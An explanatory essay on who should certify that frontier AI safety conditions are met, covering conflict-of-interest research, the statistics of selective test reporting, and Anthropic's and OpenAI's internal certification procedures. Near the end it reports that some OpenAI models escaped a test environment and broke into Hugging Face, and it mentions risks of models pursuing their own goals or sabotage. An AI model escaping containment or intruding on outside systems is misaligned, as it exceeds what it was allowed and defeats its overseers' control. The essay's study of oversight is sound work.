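# Who should certify that AI safety conditions have been met

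## What it means to certify an AI safety condition

Companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, have promised to release a model or use it internally only if it meets stated safety conditions. Certifying such a condition means formally judging that it has been met. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed in 2023 that developers publish policies of this kind, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a policy as of December 2025. The promises follow the form described in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), in which certain protections must be in place if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since built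 on the company policies, as GovAI, a research institute, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Someone has to judge whether the "if" in a safety commitment has come true and whether the "then" is good enough. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced, sixteen companies undertook to go ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The companies therefore make this judgement themselves, and they usually gain from finding that the risks are low enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) describes proposals to move the judgement elsewhere, ranging from independent audits and certified private verifiers to a government body that approves AI systems before release.

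Arguments about these proposals tend to treat three separate questions as one: who decides whether a condition has been met, who pays that person, and what evidence that person must see. A private auditor can be formally independent yet rely on the developer's fees for income, and a government agency with full legal power can make its decision after reading only a summary that the developer wrote.

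### An invented case

Calder, an invented company, has just trained a model called Calder-5 and wants to sell access to it. A year earlier, Calder published a safety framework, the document in which a developer sets its thresholds and explains what it will do when a model reaches them. A threshold is the level of a dangerous capability, or of risk, at which a safety condition starts to apply or at which the model breaches it. A model reaches Calder's threshold if it gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. The safety condition is the requirement that must hold before Calder trains the model further, uses it internally or releases it. Calder must show either that Calder-5 gives novices no meaningful help or that the safeguards around it hold.

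Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's version, which METR quotes, counts the help a model gives novices beyond what the tools of 2021 would have given them. Both thresholds describe what a model can do rather than how much harm will follow. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, calls capability an indirect proxy for risk, though developers use capability thresholds more than any other kind.

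The two halves of Calder's condition need different evidence. For the first half, Calder recruits forty science graduates and gives them a harmless laboratory exercise that resembles the hard parts of the real task. All may use the internet, and half may also use Calder-5. The graduates with the model complete an average of 9 of the 20 steps, and those without it complete 7. For the second half, Calder has filters that block dangerous questions and answers, checks on who may use the model without those filters, and security against theft of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and a thief who has them can run it without filters. Calder pays specialists to attack the filters for three weeks. They find two ways through, and Calder closes both.

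The evidence narrows the question of whether Calder has met the condition but doesn't settle it. The two extra steps might reflect meaningful help or luck, and the specialists might have found every weakness or only the two easiest to find. An identifiable person, employed by a particular organization, therefore has to judge whether the condition has been met.

### The chain of certification

Other industries call this conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements or standards. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, describes it as a series of linked activities. Applied to Calder-5, the series has five steps.

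1. Someone sets the condition. Calder wrote its own. A badly drawn condition can ruin everything after it: Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a safety standard that covers a coffee pot's cord and leaves out its heating element. Calder's condition covers novices, so a pass tells nobody anything about experts.
2. Someone gathers evidence, through tests, inspections or audits. A test report records what happened in the test. It does not yet amount to a finding that the product conforms.
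3. Someone judges whether the evidence shows that the condition is met, and issues a statement to that effect. This is the certifier.
4. Someone can act on the judgement. Calder's board can hold the release back, a regulator with the power could forbid it, and a large customer could refuse to buy. If nobody can do any of these things, a fail costs Calder nothing.
5. Someone checks the judge. An outside authority can examine the certifier's competence before licensing it (accreditation). It can also have a sample of the certifier's measurements repeated independently (a back-check), or test products that have already passed.

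Different people can be responsible for different links, and much of the confusion about "independent" assessment comes from not asking which link is independent. For example, Calder could have a university run its trial of forty graduates and still handle the third link itself.

### Three arrangements, and their mixtures

The three main arrangements differ in who judges whether the condition has been met. Under self-certification, the developer judges and declares that it has met its own condition. Under accredited third-party certification, a private body licensed by a public or recognised authority judges the developer's compliance. Under government review, a public agency examines the evidence and makes the judgement itself. An agency that only licenses private certifiers is not doing government review in this sense, because it judges the certifiers rather than the models.

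ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, classes work by an outside consultant as "first-party", meaning the firm's own, if the firm controls the consultant. So if Calder brings in distinguished biologists who report to its management, and management makes the decision, Calder has certified itself. The vocabulary also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An auditor free of Calder's control may still lack impartiality because it wants next year's contract.

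Government does not fit neatly into the standard scheme. ISO/IEC gives regulators as one example of a "second party", because they represent a product's users. An archived NIST web page, *Learn the Basics*, instead lists government as a separate party. Listing it separately suits AI better, because a biological weapon made with a model's help could harm people who never used the model.

Working certification systems seldom rely on only one kind of certifier. In the United States, a private body must certify a radio transmitter before it goes on sale, but the Federal Communications Commission approves those bodies and requires them to take samples from suppliers or the market, retest them and report every year. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, recognises private laboratories in a similar way and audits them. Suppliers that certify their own products may also use an independent laboratory's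 test reports as evidence. Frontier AI has a similar mixture, in which developers decide when their models are ready but draw on outside tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found problems, which the developers then fixed.

Carnahan and Phelps also say when a supplier's word is generally thought to be enough: when the consequences of a bad product are low, when there are suitable penalties for selling one, or when it can be taken off the market. Calder-5 does poorly on the first condition because of the nature of the threshold. Whether it can be recalled depends on how it has spread. Calder can within minutes switch off a model running on its own computers, but it cannot take back published or stolen weights, or what users have already learned.

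### What a pass is worth to the developer

A pass lets Calder start selling. If Calder-5 would bring in a hypothetical $30 million a week, eight more weeks of trials would delay $240 million of revenue, and Calder would never get some of it because customers would sign with a rival in the meantime. A developer that looks a step behind may also find it harder to raise money and hire. If Calder passes by showing that the model gives no meaningful help, it can also avoid the heavier safeguards, which require staff and computing power and annoy legitimate biologists whose questions the filters block.

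Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, because a developer pursues capability, speed and market position while also deciding when its own system is too risky to release. They describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. They give no figures, so the strength of these incentives is a guess. Developers also have reasons to be cautious, since a company whose model helped cause an outbreak would face lawsuits and disgrace, and many of its staff would be horrified. But a company can lose no more than it is worth, and the damage from a pandemic could exceed that many times over. A judgement is motivated when it is influenced, knowingly or not, in favour of the answer that benefits the judge, and these incentives can affect even an honest person's reading of "9 steps against 7".

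Outsiders could correct for the pull if they could look for themselves, but mostly they can't. They can test the product on sale, but not a version that Calder runs only internally, and they don't know which tests Calder tried and dropped. There are good reasons for some of the secrecy, because publishing everything would partly undermine the safeguards. When Anthropic published its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), it removed company secrets, unfinished analyses and details that could help an attacker. It also kept a list of the specific weapons capabilities that worried it, and under an earlier version of its policy it shared that list only with selected organisations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

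The developer has the access needed to check whether a safety condition has been met, but it also has a stake in the answer. A certifier is supposed to have the access without the stake, so that the public, which has neither, can rely on its word. Anthropic itself writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to determine which safety arguments are adequate.

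### What a certificate is worth to everyone else

A certifier can make two kinds of error. It can certify a model that does not meet the condition (a false pass) or refuse to certify a model that does (a false fail). How informative a certificate is depends on how often each error happens.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 800 meet the condition and 200 do not. Two certifiers each pass 95% of the models that meet it. The strict one also passes 10% of the models that don't, and the lenient one passes 70%.

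| | Strict certifier | Lenient certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models passed | 760 | 760 |
| Unsafe models passed (false passes) | 20 | 140 |
| All certified models | 780 | 900 |
| Unsafe share of certified models | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Safe models refused (false fails) | 40 | 40 |

With no certifier, 20% of the models would be unsafe. About 2.5% of models with the strict certificate are unsafe, compared with 15.6% of those with the lenient one. The lenient certificate is therefore hardly better than none, even though its certifier rejected 60 unsafe models.

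The arithmetic is easiest to see in odds. Before certification there is one unsafe model for every four safe ones. A certificate multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two pass rates:

$$\frac{\text{unsafe}}{\text{safe}} \text{ among certified models} = \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{0.10}{0.95} \approx 0.026$$

Replacing 0.10 with 0.70 gives 0.18. If the certifier passed unsafe models as often as safe ones, the ratio would be 1 and the certificate would carry no information, regardless of how much paperwork supported it. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only half of the submitted models met the condition, 9.5% of the strict certifier's passes would be unsafe, even though its error rates had not changed.

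The two errors harm different people. A false pass for Calder-5 puts a model that can help a novice build a weapon into general use, which endangers strangers. After a false fail, Calder loses sales and pays for safeguards it did not need, and researchers lose a useful tool. A false fail may also reduce safety. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pushed on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. That could be right in a particular race, though Anthropic says the situation has not yet arisen. Any developer that thinks itself more responsible than its rivals could make the same argument, and most developers probably think this of themselves.

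A certifier can reduce false passes by making the limit stricter, or false fails by loosening it, but each change increases the other error. Suppose everyone agrees that three extra steps in Calder's trial would count as meaningful help. A trial of forty people gives a noisy measurement, so a cautious certifier might fail any model that adds more than one and a half steps, and Calder-5, at two, would fail. Measurement specialists call the gap between the true limit and the stricter working limit a guard band. It reduces false passes but increases false fails, and only better evidence (here, a larger trial) reduces both. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international body for legal metrology, describes where to set the working limit as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences. According to *ChatGPT agent*, its safety document for the product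 of that name, OpenAI leaned toward caution and applied its biology safeguards without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice.

False passes are also harder to discover than false fails. Calder will learn of a false fail the same afternoon and complain, but a false pass may go unnoticed unless someone misuses the model and investigators trace the help back to it. The certifier's pass rate alone doesn't reveal false passes either. In the table, the lenient certifier passes 90% of models and the strict one passes 78%. But if 94% of models met the condition, the strict certifier would also pass 90%, and fewer than one in a hundred of its certificates would be wrong. To distinguish these two situations, someone has to retest models that have already passed.

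## How an interested judge arrives at the convenient answer

Someone who interprets "9 steps against 7" on Calder's behalf can reach the convenient answer in two ways. She can lie, writing that Calder-5 doesn't give novices meaningful help when she believes it does. Or she can make a motivated judgement, sincerely coming to believe that two extra steps in a trial of forty people mean very little. Her written conclusion would look the same in both cases.

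Lying and sincere bias need different remedies. A liar weighs the gain from hiding the truth against the chance of getting caught, so inspections and penalties should deter her if they are heavy enough. Someone who believes her own verdict sees no reason to fear an inspector, so remedies have to act before she reaches it, by removing her stake in the answer or leaving her fewer choices to make. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, argue that US lawmakers treated sincere bias as if it were lying when they raised the criminal penalties for accounting fraud in 2002. They also give an example of a judge confusing the two. A friendship can affect how a judge reads a case even when no one is trying to buy a ruling, but Justice Antonin Scalia responded as if the concern were bribery when he refused to withdraw from a 2004 Supreme Court case involving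 Vice President Cheney, a friend who had recently flown him to a duck hunt. He scoffed at the idea that a justice could be "bought so cheap".

### One case file, two sides

The best-known experiments on this use a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Two people, one playing each side, read the same 27 pages of material from a real Texas case. Each privately guesses what a judge who read those pages awarded, and earns a bonus for a close guess. They then have thirty minutes to settle, and both pay legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement. The judge had awarded $30,560. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that in the early rounds, plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice the defendants', even though the bonus gave both sides a reason to guess accurately.

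A 1995 version of the experiment, described in Autor's (2006) lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, changed only when participants learned their role. Half learned it before reading the file, and the other half learned it after reading the file and making their guesses. Pairs who knew their roles before reading were more likely to fail to settle. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information, because people who already have a side weigh the facts differently as they read.

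Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. They still call the replication a success, which seems generous. But in their data, how participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing their role, so the mechanism has more support than the original effect size.

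Babcock and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the bias. They ran the lawsuit with 49 pairs of business students and asked about half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. In those pairs, the average gap between the two sides' guesses was about $4,700, compared with $21,800 in the others, and 4% failed to settle, compared with 35%. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had done nothing, because they expected their opponent to show it and thought themselves immune. A lecture on motivated reasoning would therefore probably do little for Calder's safety team.

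### Paying the judge to be accurate

A certifier, unlike a plaintiff or defendant, has a duty to be neutral. Moore and colleagues tested people with that duty, 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms (nine later withdrew their answers). Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

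These auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". They rejected nearly three quarters of the accounts, yet the gap between the groups still appeared. The gap was modest, though, and the clients were imaginary. When the auditors worked out their own figures, those hired by the company again favored the company, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

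A second experiment separated what people report from what they believe. A buyer and a seller, each advised by an agent, negotiated over a small company. After advising, each agent gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the value set by a panel of eight professors, which was $14 million. On average, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their figure by about $0.13 million, but it was $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In a third experiment with much the same set-up, 57% of agents bet that they had come within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% had.

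How Moore and colleagues paid the agents made no significant difference to these private valuations. Agents on a flat fee leaned toward their side, as did agents who shared in the result or hoped for repeat business. This suggests that a fixed fee alone won't make a certifier neutral if she still thinks of the developer as her client. But the test was weak, because 56 agents spread over six groups were too few to detect anything but a large effect of pay.

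The results also call for caution because the reward for objectivity was only three dollars and no participant risked a lawsuit. Moore and colleagues concede that the lack of punishment limits their results, and that agents may just have wanted to be consistent with their earlier public statements. Even if they did, certification would have the same problem, because a certifier who has already passed Calder-3 and Calder-4 also has a record to be consistent with.

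### Experts scoring the same offenders

Courts in some US states rely on forensic psychologists to predict how dangerous a sex offender will be after his sentence ends. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files, and deceived some into thinking they worked for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts received free training in two standard scoring instruments and returned three weeks later to score files at $100 each. A retired lawyer, playing the attorney for one side or the other, talked to them for fifteen minutes.

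On a checklist for psychopathy, where scores of 30 or more signal danger, the "prosecution" experts averaged about three points higher than the "defence" experts on all three main files. When the researchers compared every possible pair of opposing experts, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, a gap that ordinary measurement error would produce less than 3% of the time. Experience made no difference. When the researchers later showed the experts their scores, older and younger experts each thought the other group was the one vulnerable to bias.

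Murrie and colleagues assigned experts to sides at random, so the gap can't come from lawyers picking experts who already agree with them. In real cases, lawyers do choose their experts, and *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that the field studies, which also find partisan patterns, can't show where the partiality comes from. A developer that chooses its own certifier might benefit both from the choice and from the certifier's drift toward whoever hired it.

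The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* notes that the bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two instruments. Stricter scoring therefore seems to help, but it can also move the discretion to another step, such as reporting the score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 evaluators who use a version of the more objective instrument. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting the score in ways that convey the lowest possible risk, for instance by choosing which group of past offenders to compare the person with.

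Later experiments are less clear-cut. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous German case of alleged child abuse and varied which side had retained them. Ratings of the allegation's credibility differed in the expected direction, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The side did affect which evidence participants called most important. Half of them also used a structured method from intelligence analysis, marking each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, but this made no significant difference. Otzipka and Volbert also review two earlier projects that used the same letters from lawyers to create the bias. Only one produced the bias, and in that project asking people to consider the evidence on both sides did not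 remove it, so the remedy that worked so well on business students may not work on experts.

### Announcing the conflict

When a conflict of interest can't be removed, people usually suggest disclosing it so that the audience can make allowances. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could examine the jar closely and sent the estimators a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high. In one group, estimators saw a note in large bold type saying that their adviser was paid for high guesses. The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation gives the results.

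| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Estimators discounted it a little more, but not enough to offset the advisers' added exaggeration, and the estimators' errors grew. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who have disclosed a conflict may feel free to push harder because the estimator has been warned, and may also exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect.

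Unlike in the experiment with the buyers' and sellers' agents, the advisers' private estimates barely moved (first row of the table), so most of them knew that they were exaggerating. Disclosure here encouraged something closer to lying than to motivated judgement. The experiment also had a flaw, which Cain admits. Nearly everyone undervalued the jars, so an estimator who sensibly marked down inflated advice could end up further from the truth.

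Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict of interest. In three experiments by Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who would have had to disclose a conflict tended to turn it down so that they would have nothing to disclose. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews evidence from medicine, which is mixed. A disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of several classes of drugs, while a federal one had little effect on drug companies' average payments to prescribers and led to larger payments to fewer doctors. Calder cannot avoid having a stake in Calder-5, but a duty to disclose might do some good for an outside auditor, who can turn down consulting work from Calder.

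### Where the choices enter a safety judgement

In all these experiments the bias worked through choices that the evidence left open. A safety judgement has at least five of them.

The developer first chooses which tests to run. Calder gave science graduates a laboratory exercise, but it could have tested whether the model helps them plan the work, buy materials or find out why an experiment failed. Calder-5 might help a lot with one of these tasks and little with another. Calder also chose which group to compare with the people using Calder-5. Novices with last year's models would do better than novices with only the internet, so comparing against them would make Calder-5 look less helpful and therefore safer. There are reasonable arguments for each option, but someone hoping for a pass will more easily remember the arguments for the option that makes a pass more likely.

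Then there is how hard the testers try. Calder's specialists found two ways through the filters, but with twice the time or better pay they might have found five. Nobody has to cheat for the search to fall short; people who would rather find nothing just go home at six. The report will contain the same sentence about two closed weaknesses either way. (Even a determined tester can miss what a model can do, which is a separate problem and comes later.)

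A slanted search can also mislead a neutral judge who only reads the results. Autor describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky in which people playing detectives believed either that most suspects were guilty or that most were innocent. Outsiders who heard only the tapes judged 40% of suspects guilty when the detectives expected guilt and 30% when they expected innocence. The difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard, but if it is real, giving the final decision to an independent body won't be enough while the developer still gathers the evidence.

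The wording of the threshold also leaves room for a convenient interpretation. Before the trial, someone at Calder might have said that one extra step out of twenty would be meaningful help. Once the result is two extra steps, three seems like a sensible threshold. The 1995 bargaining experiment suggests fixing the number before anyone knows which number would be convenient.

The burden of proof alone can decide the outcome. Suppose that individual graduates' scores vary with a standard deviation of four steps. With twenty people in each group, the 95% range for the model's true effect runs from about minus 0.5 to plus 4.5 steps. If someone has to prove that Calder-5 helps novices, the trial isn't enough, because the range includes zero. It also isn't enough if Calder has to prove that the help is less than three steps, because the range extends above three. A developer can report only the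 first result and truthfully write "we found no significant evidence of uplift".

Finally, someone decides when the testing stops. After a bad result, there is usually a reason to look again, such as a bug in the scoring, an unrepresentative batch of volunteers, or a filter that has since improved. Tests with good results have bugs too, but people look for them less eagerly.

### Keeping the best of several readings

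The effect of stopping at a convenient moment is easy to calculate. Suppose a model's score on a test of some dangerous capability must be below 50. The model's true score is 55, so it should fail. Each reading varies around the true score with a standard deviation of 5, following the usual bell curve. A single reading falls below 50 only if it errs downward by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. If the developer takes four independent readings and reports the lowest, the chance of a false pass is the chance that at least one of the four falls below the limit:

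$$1 - (1 - 0.16)^4 \approx 0.50$$

A developer that tests up to four times, stopping at the first pass, has the same 50% chance of passing. None of the results is falsified, but the file may contain only the last one.

To work out the damage to the certificate, suppose again that one model in five is unsafe, and that unsafe models have a true score of 55 and safe ones 45.

| What the certifier sees | Unsafe models passed | Safe models passed | Unsafe share of certified models |
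|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 16% | 84% | 4.5% |
| The lowest of four readings | 50% | 99.9% | 11% |
| The average of four readings | 2.3% | 97.7% | 0.6% |

The last two rows use the same four readings. Averaging them halves the standard deviation to 2.5, so an unsafe model needs an error of two standard deviations to get through. More testing therefore makes the certificate much better or much worse, depending on whether the certifier sees all of it. To check that nothing was left out, the certifier needs a list of every test the developer started, preferably made before the results came in. The figures assume that the readings err independently. If all four tests miss the same ability, averaging them won't reveal it.

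The same arithmetic applies when a developer tries several auditors. If four honest, unbiased auditors each make one reading and the developer publishes the report it likes best, it still gets a false pass half the time. Auditors who use similar methods will make similar mistakes, so shopping around produces fewer false passes than this. But some auditors are consistently more lenient than others, and a developer that learns which ones needs only one try. An experiment in Gujarat, discussed later, took the choice of pollution auditor away from the factories.

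### Whether professional norms are enough

Many auditors would object that none of this describes how they work. They have professional standards and face lawsuits, and a firm that approves a bad client's accounts can lose its reputation. Moore and colleagues cite Antle and colleagues (2006) and King (2002) for the view that such outside pressures should offset the incentive to please the client. AI safety researchers could add that many of them took the job because they worry about the dangers of AI.

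Moore and colleagues answer that the two kinds of pressure differ in how near they are. The auditor knows the client personally and will see the client's reaction to a bad report next week. The investors who rely on the report are strangers, and a lawsuit will come years later if it comes at all. Moore and colleagues see no reason why these pressures should cancel out. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the way a conflict of interest compromises professionals, often without their noticing. This is convincing about the direction of the pressure, but experiments with $3 bonuses can't settle how many real audits go wrong.

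Reputation is a weaker safeguard in AI than in accounting. A company with false accounts tends to run out of money eventually, and people then ask who signed the accounts, but a false pass for Calder-5 may never come to light. A certifier also has a reputation among developers, who may prefer a certifier known for being easy to work with.

Some evidence suggests that certain norms help. In a 1996 study by Buchman, Tetlock and Reed, cited by Moore and colleagues, auditors who felt accountable to others in their own firm were less likely to issue a favourable report than auditors who felt accountable to the client. In Otzipka and Volbert's experiment, all the groups were sceptical of the allegation, with average ratings between 19 and 32 out of 100. German experts must rule out the alternative explanations before they call a statement credible, and Otzipka and Volbert think this habit may have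 hidden the difference between the sides. If so, a firm rule about the burden of proof did more to narrow the gap in ratings than the structured method did.

Most professional codes are vaguer. Under the American Medical Association's code, for example, physicians were never to put their own financial interests above their patients' welfare, but it was left to them to judge when they were doing so. Professionals are not very good at judging that. In research described by Carnegie Mellon University, physicians and financial planners showed motivated bias even when assessing conflict-of-interest rules for their own field. This is a reason not to let AI developers or their auditors write such rules alone.

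## How AI developers certify themselves

Employees of the companies that build frontier models make nearly all the choices that can bias a safety judgement, from picking the tests to deciding when to stop testing. The companies' own policies set out which employees make these choices, who can overrule them, and who can change the rules.

### From the first test to the signature

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. It covers every publicly available model, plus any internal model that Anthropic considers significantly more dangerous than those it has already reported on. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. They decide whether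 the risk assessment is adequate and whether training or release can go ahead. They send the report to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after approving it. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors.

Anthropic's board normally learns of a decision after others have made it. However, the board and the trust must both approve if a major role in the case for going ahead is played by what Anthropic calls marginal risk, which is roughly the argument that rivals' models make the danger unavoidable anyway. Requiring extra approval here is sensible, because a company that wants to release a model will find this argument very tempting. But the people who wrote and approved the report will presumably also judge how large a role the argument played.

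Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with every model. If it releases a model between reports, it publishes a separate risk analysis only when it judges the new model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also leaves approval to the company's own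 governance bodies.

It is less clear who does the underlying work at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

None of these procedures gives anyone outside the company a veto. The staff may be the more interesting check. Anthropic shows the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, takes anonymous complaints about breaches of the policy, reports those complaints to the board every quarter, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. Until July 2026 it had promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, but they now get a lightly redacted one. About once a year an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures,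 but not whether its conclusions were right.

### Rules that the developer can rewrite

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some changes tightened the rules. In April, for instance, the trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewer.

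The February rewrite weakened the most important promise. GovAI writes that under the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to following those recommendations on its own. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

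Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. Both promises depend on what Anthropic believes about other companies, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either condition holds.

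Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, under its April 2025 update, would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if another lab had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk".

Smaller revisions can matter too. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits several lapses during the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for showing a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that every lapse posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests to six months because the short deadline had encouraged rushed work. Publishing the lapses suggests that Anthropic was not trying to hide them, but it found them, rated their seriousness and then relaxed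 the rule without needing anyone else's agreement.

A revision from July 2026 shows how much can hang on a definition. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research itself, and a model can reach it if progress runs at double its normal rate. Anthropic's example starts from a year in which computing power and better methods each contribute a threefold gain, or ninefold together. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

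$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

Now suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain to threefold, and AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, since 3 × 3 = 9, but overall progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic made clear in July that it would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. That's a fair reason, but the definition also affects when Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report. Unless the trust asks for a review, Anthropic has to arrange one only when the report is heavily redacted and covers a model past this threshold.

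### Decisions under doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic applied a stronger set of protections, called ASL-3, to its model Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, but it couldn't rule that out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that month allowed the company to go without the protections only if it found the model "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Under such a rule, a developer whose test is inconclusive, like Calder's, has to apply the protections.

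The protections also became slightly easier to provide that month. On 14 May Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. Previously it had excluded only those working for a state. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made the change just when it needed to meet the standard.

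In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The company therefore did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, even though it had reached the more convenient finding. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy that set the threshold.

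Anthropic's biology thresholds leave at least as much to judgement. In 2026 the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns help for people with basic technical training. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. A model reaches that level if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, and so produce a new weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Nobody can test this directly, so the company relies on substitutes, such as the model's performance on parts of the problem, and on experts' opinions of its answers. Anthropic had also reworded the threshold in May to match more closely the danger it had in mind. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

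In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, early evidence suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that from 7 August the company treated "may be Critical" as enough to require its strictest security. The company also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

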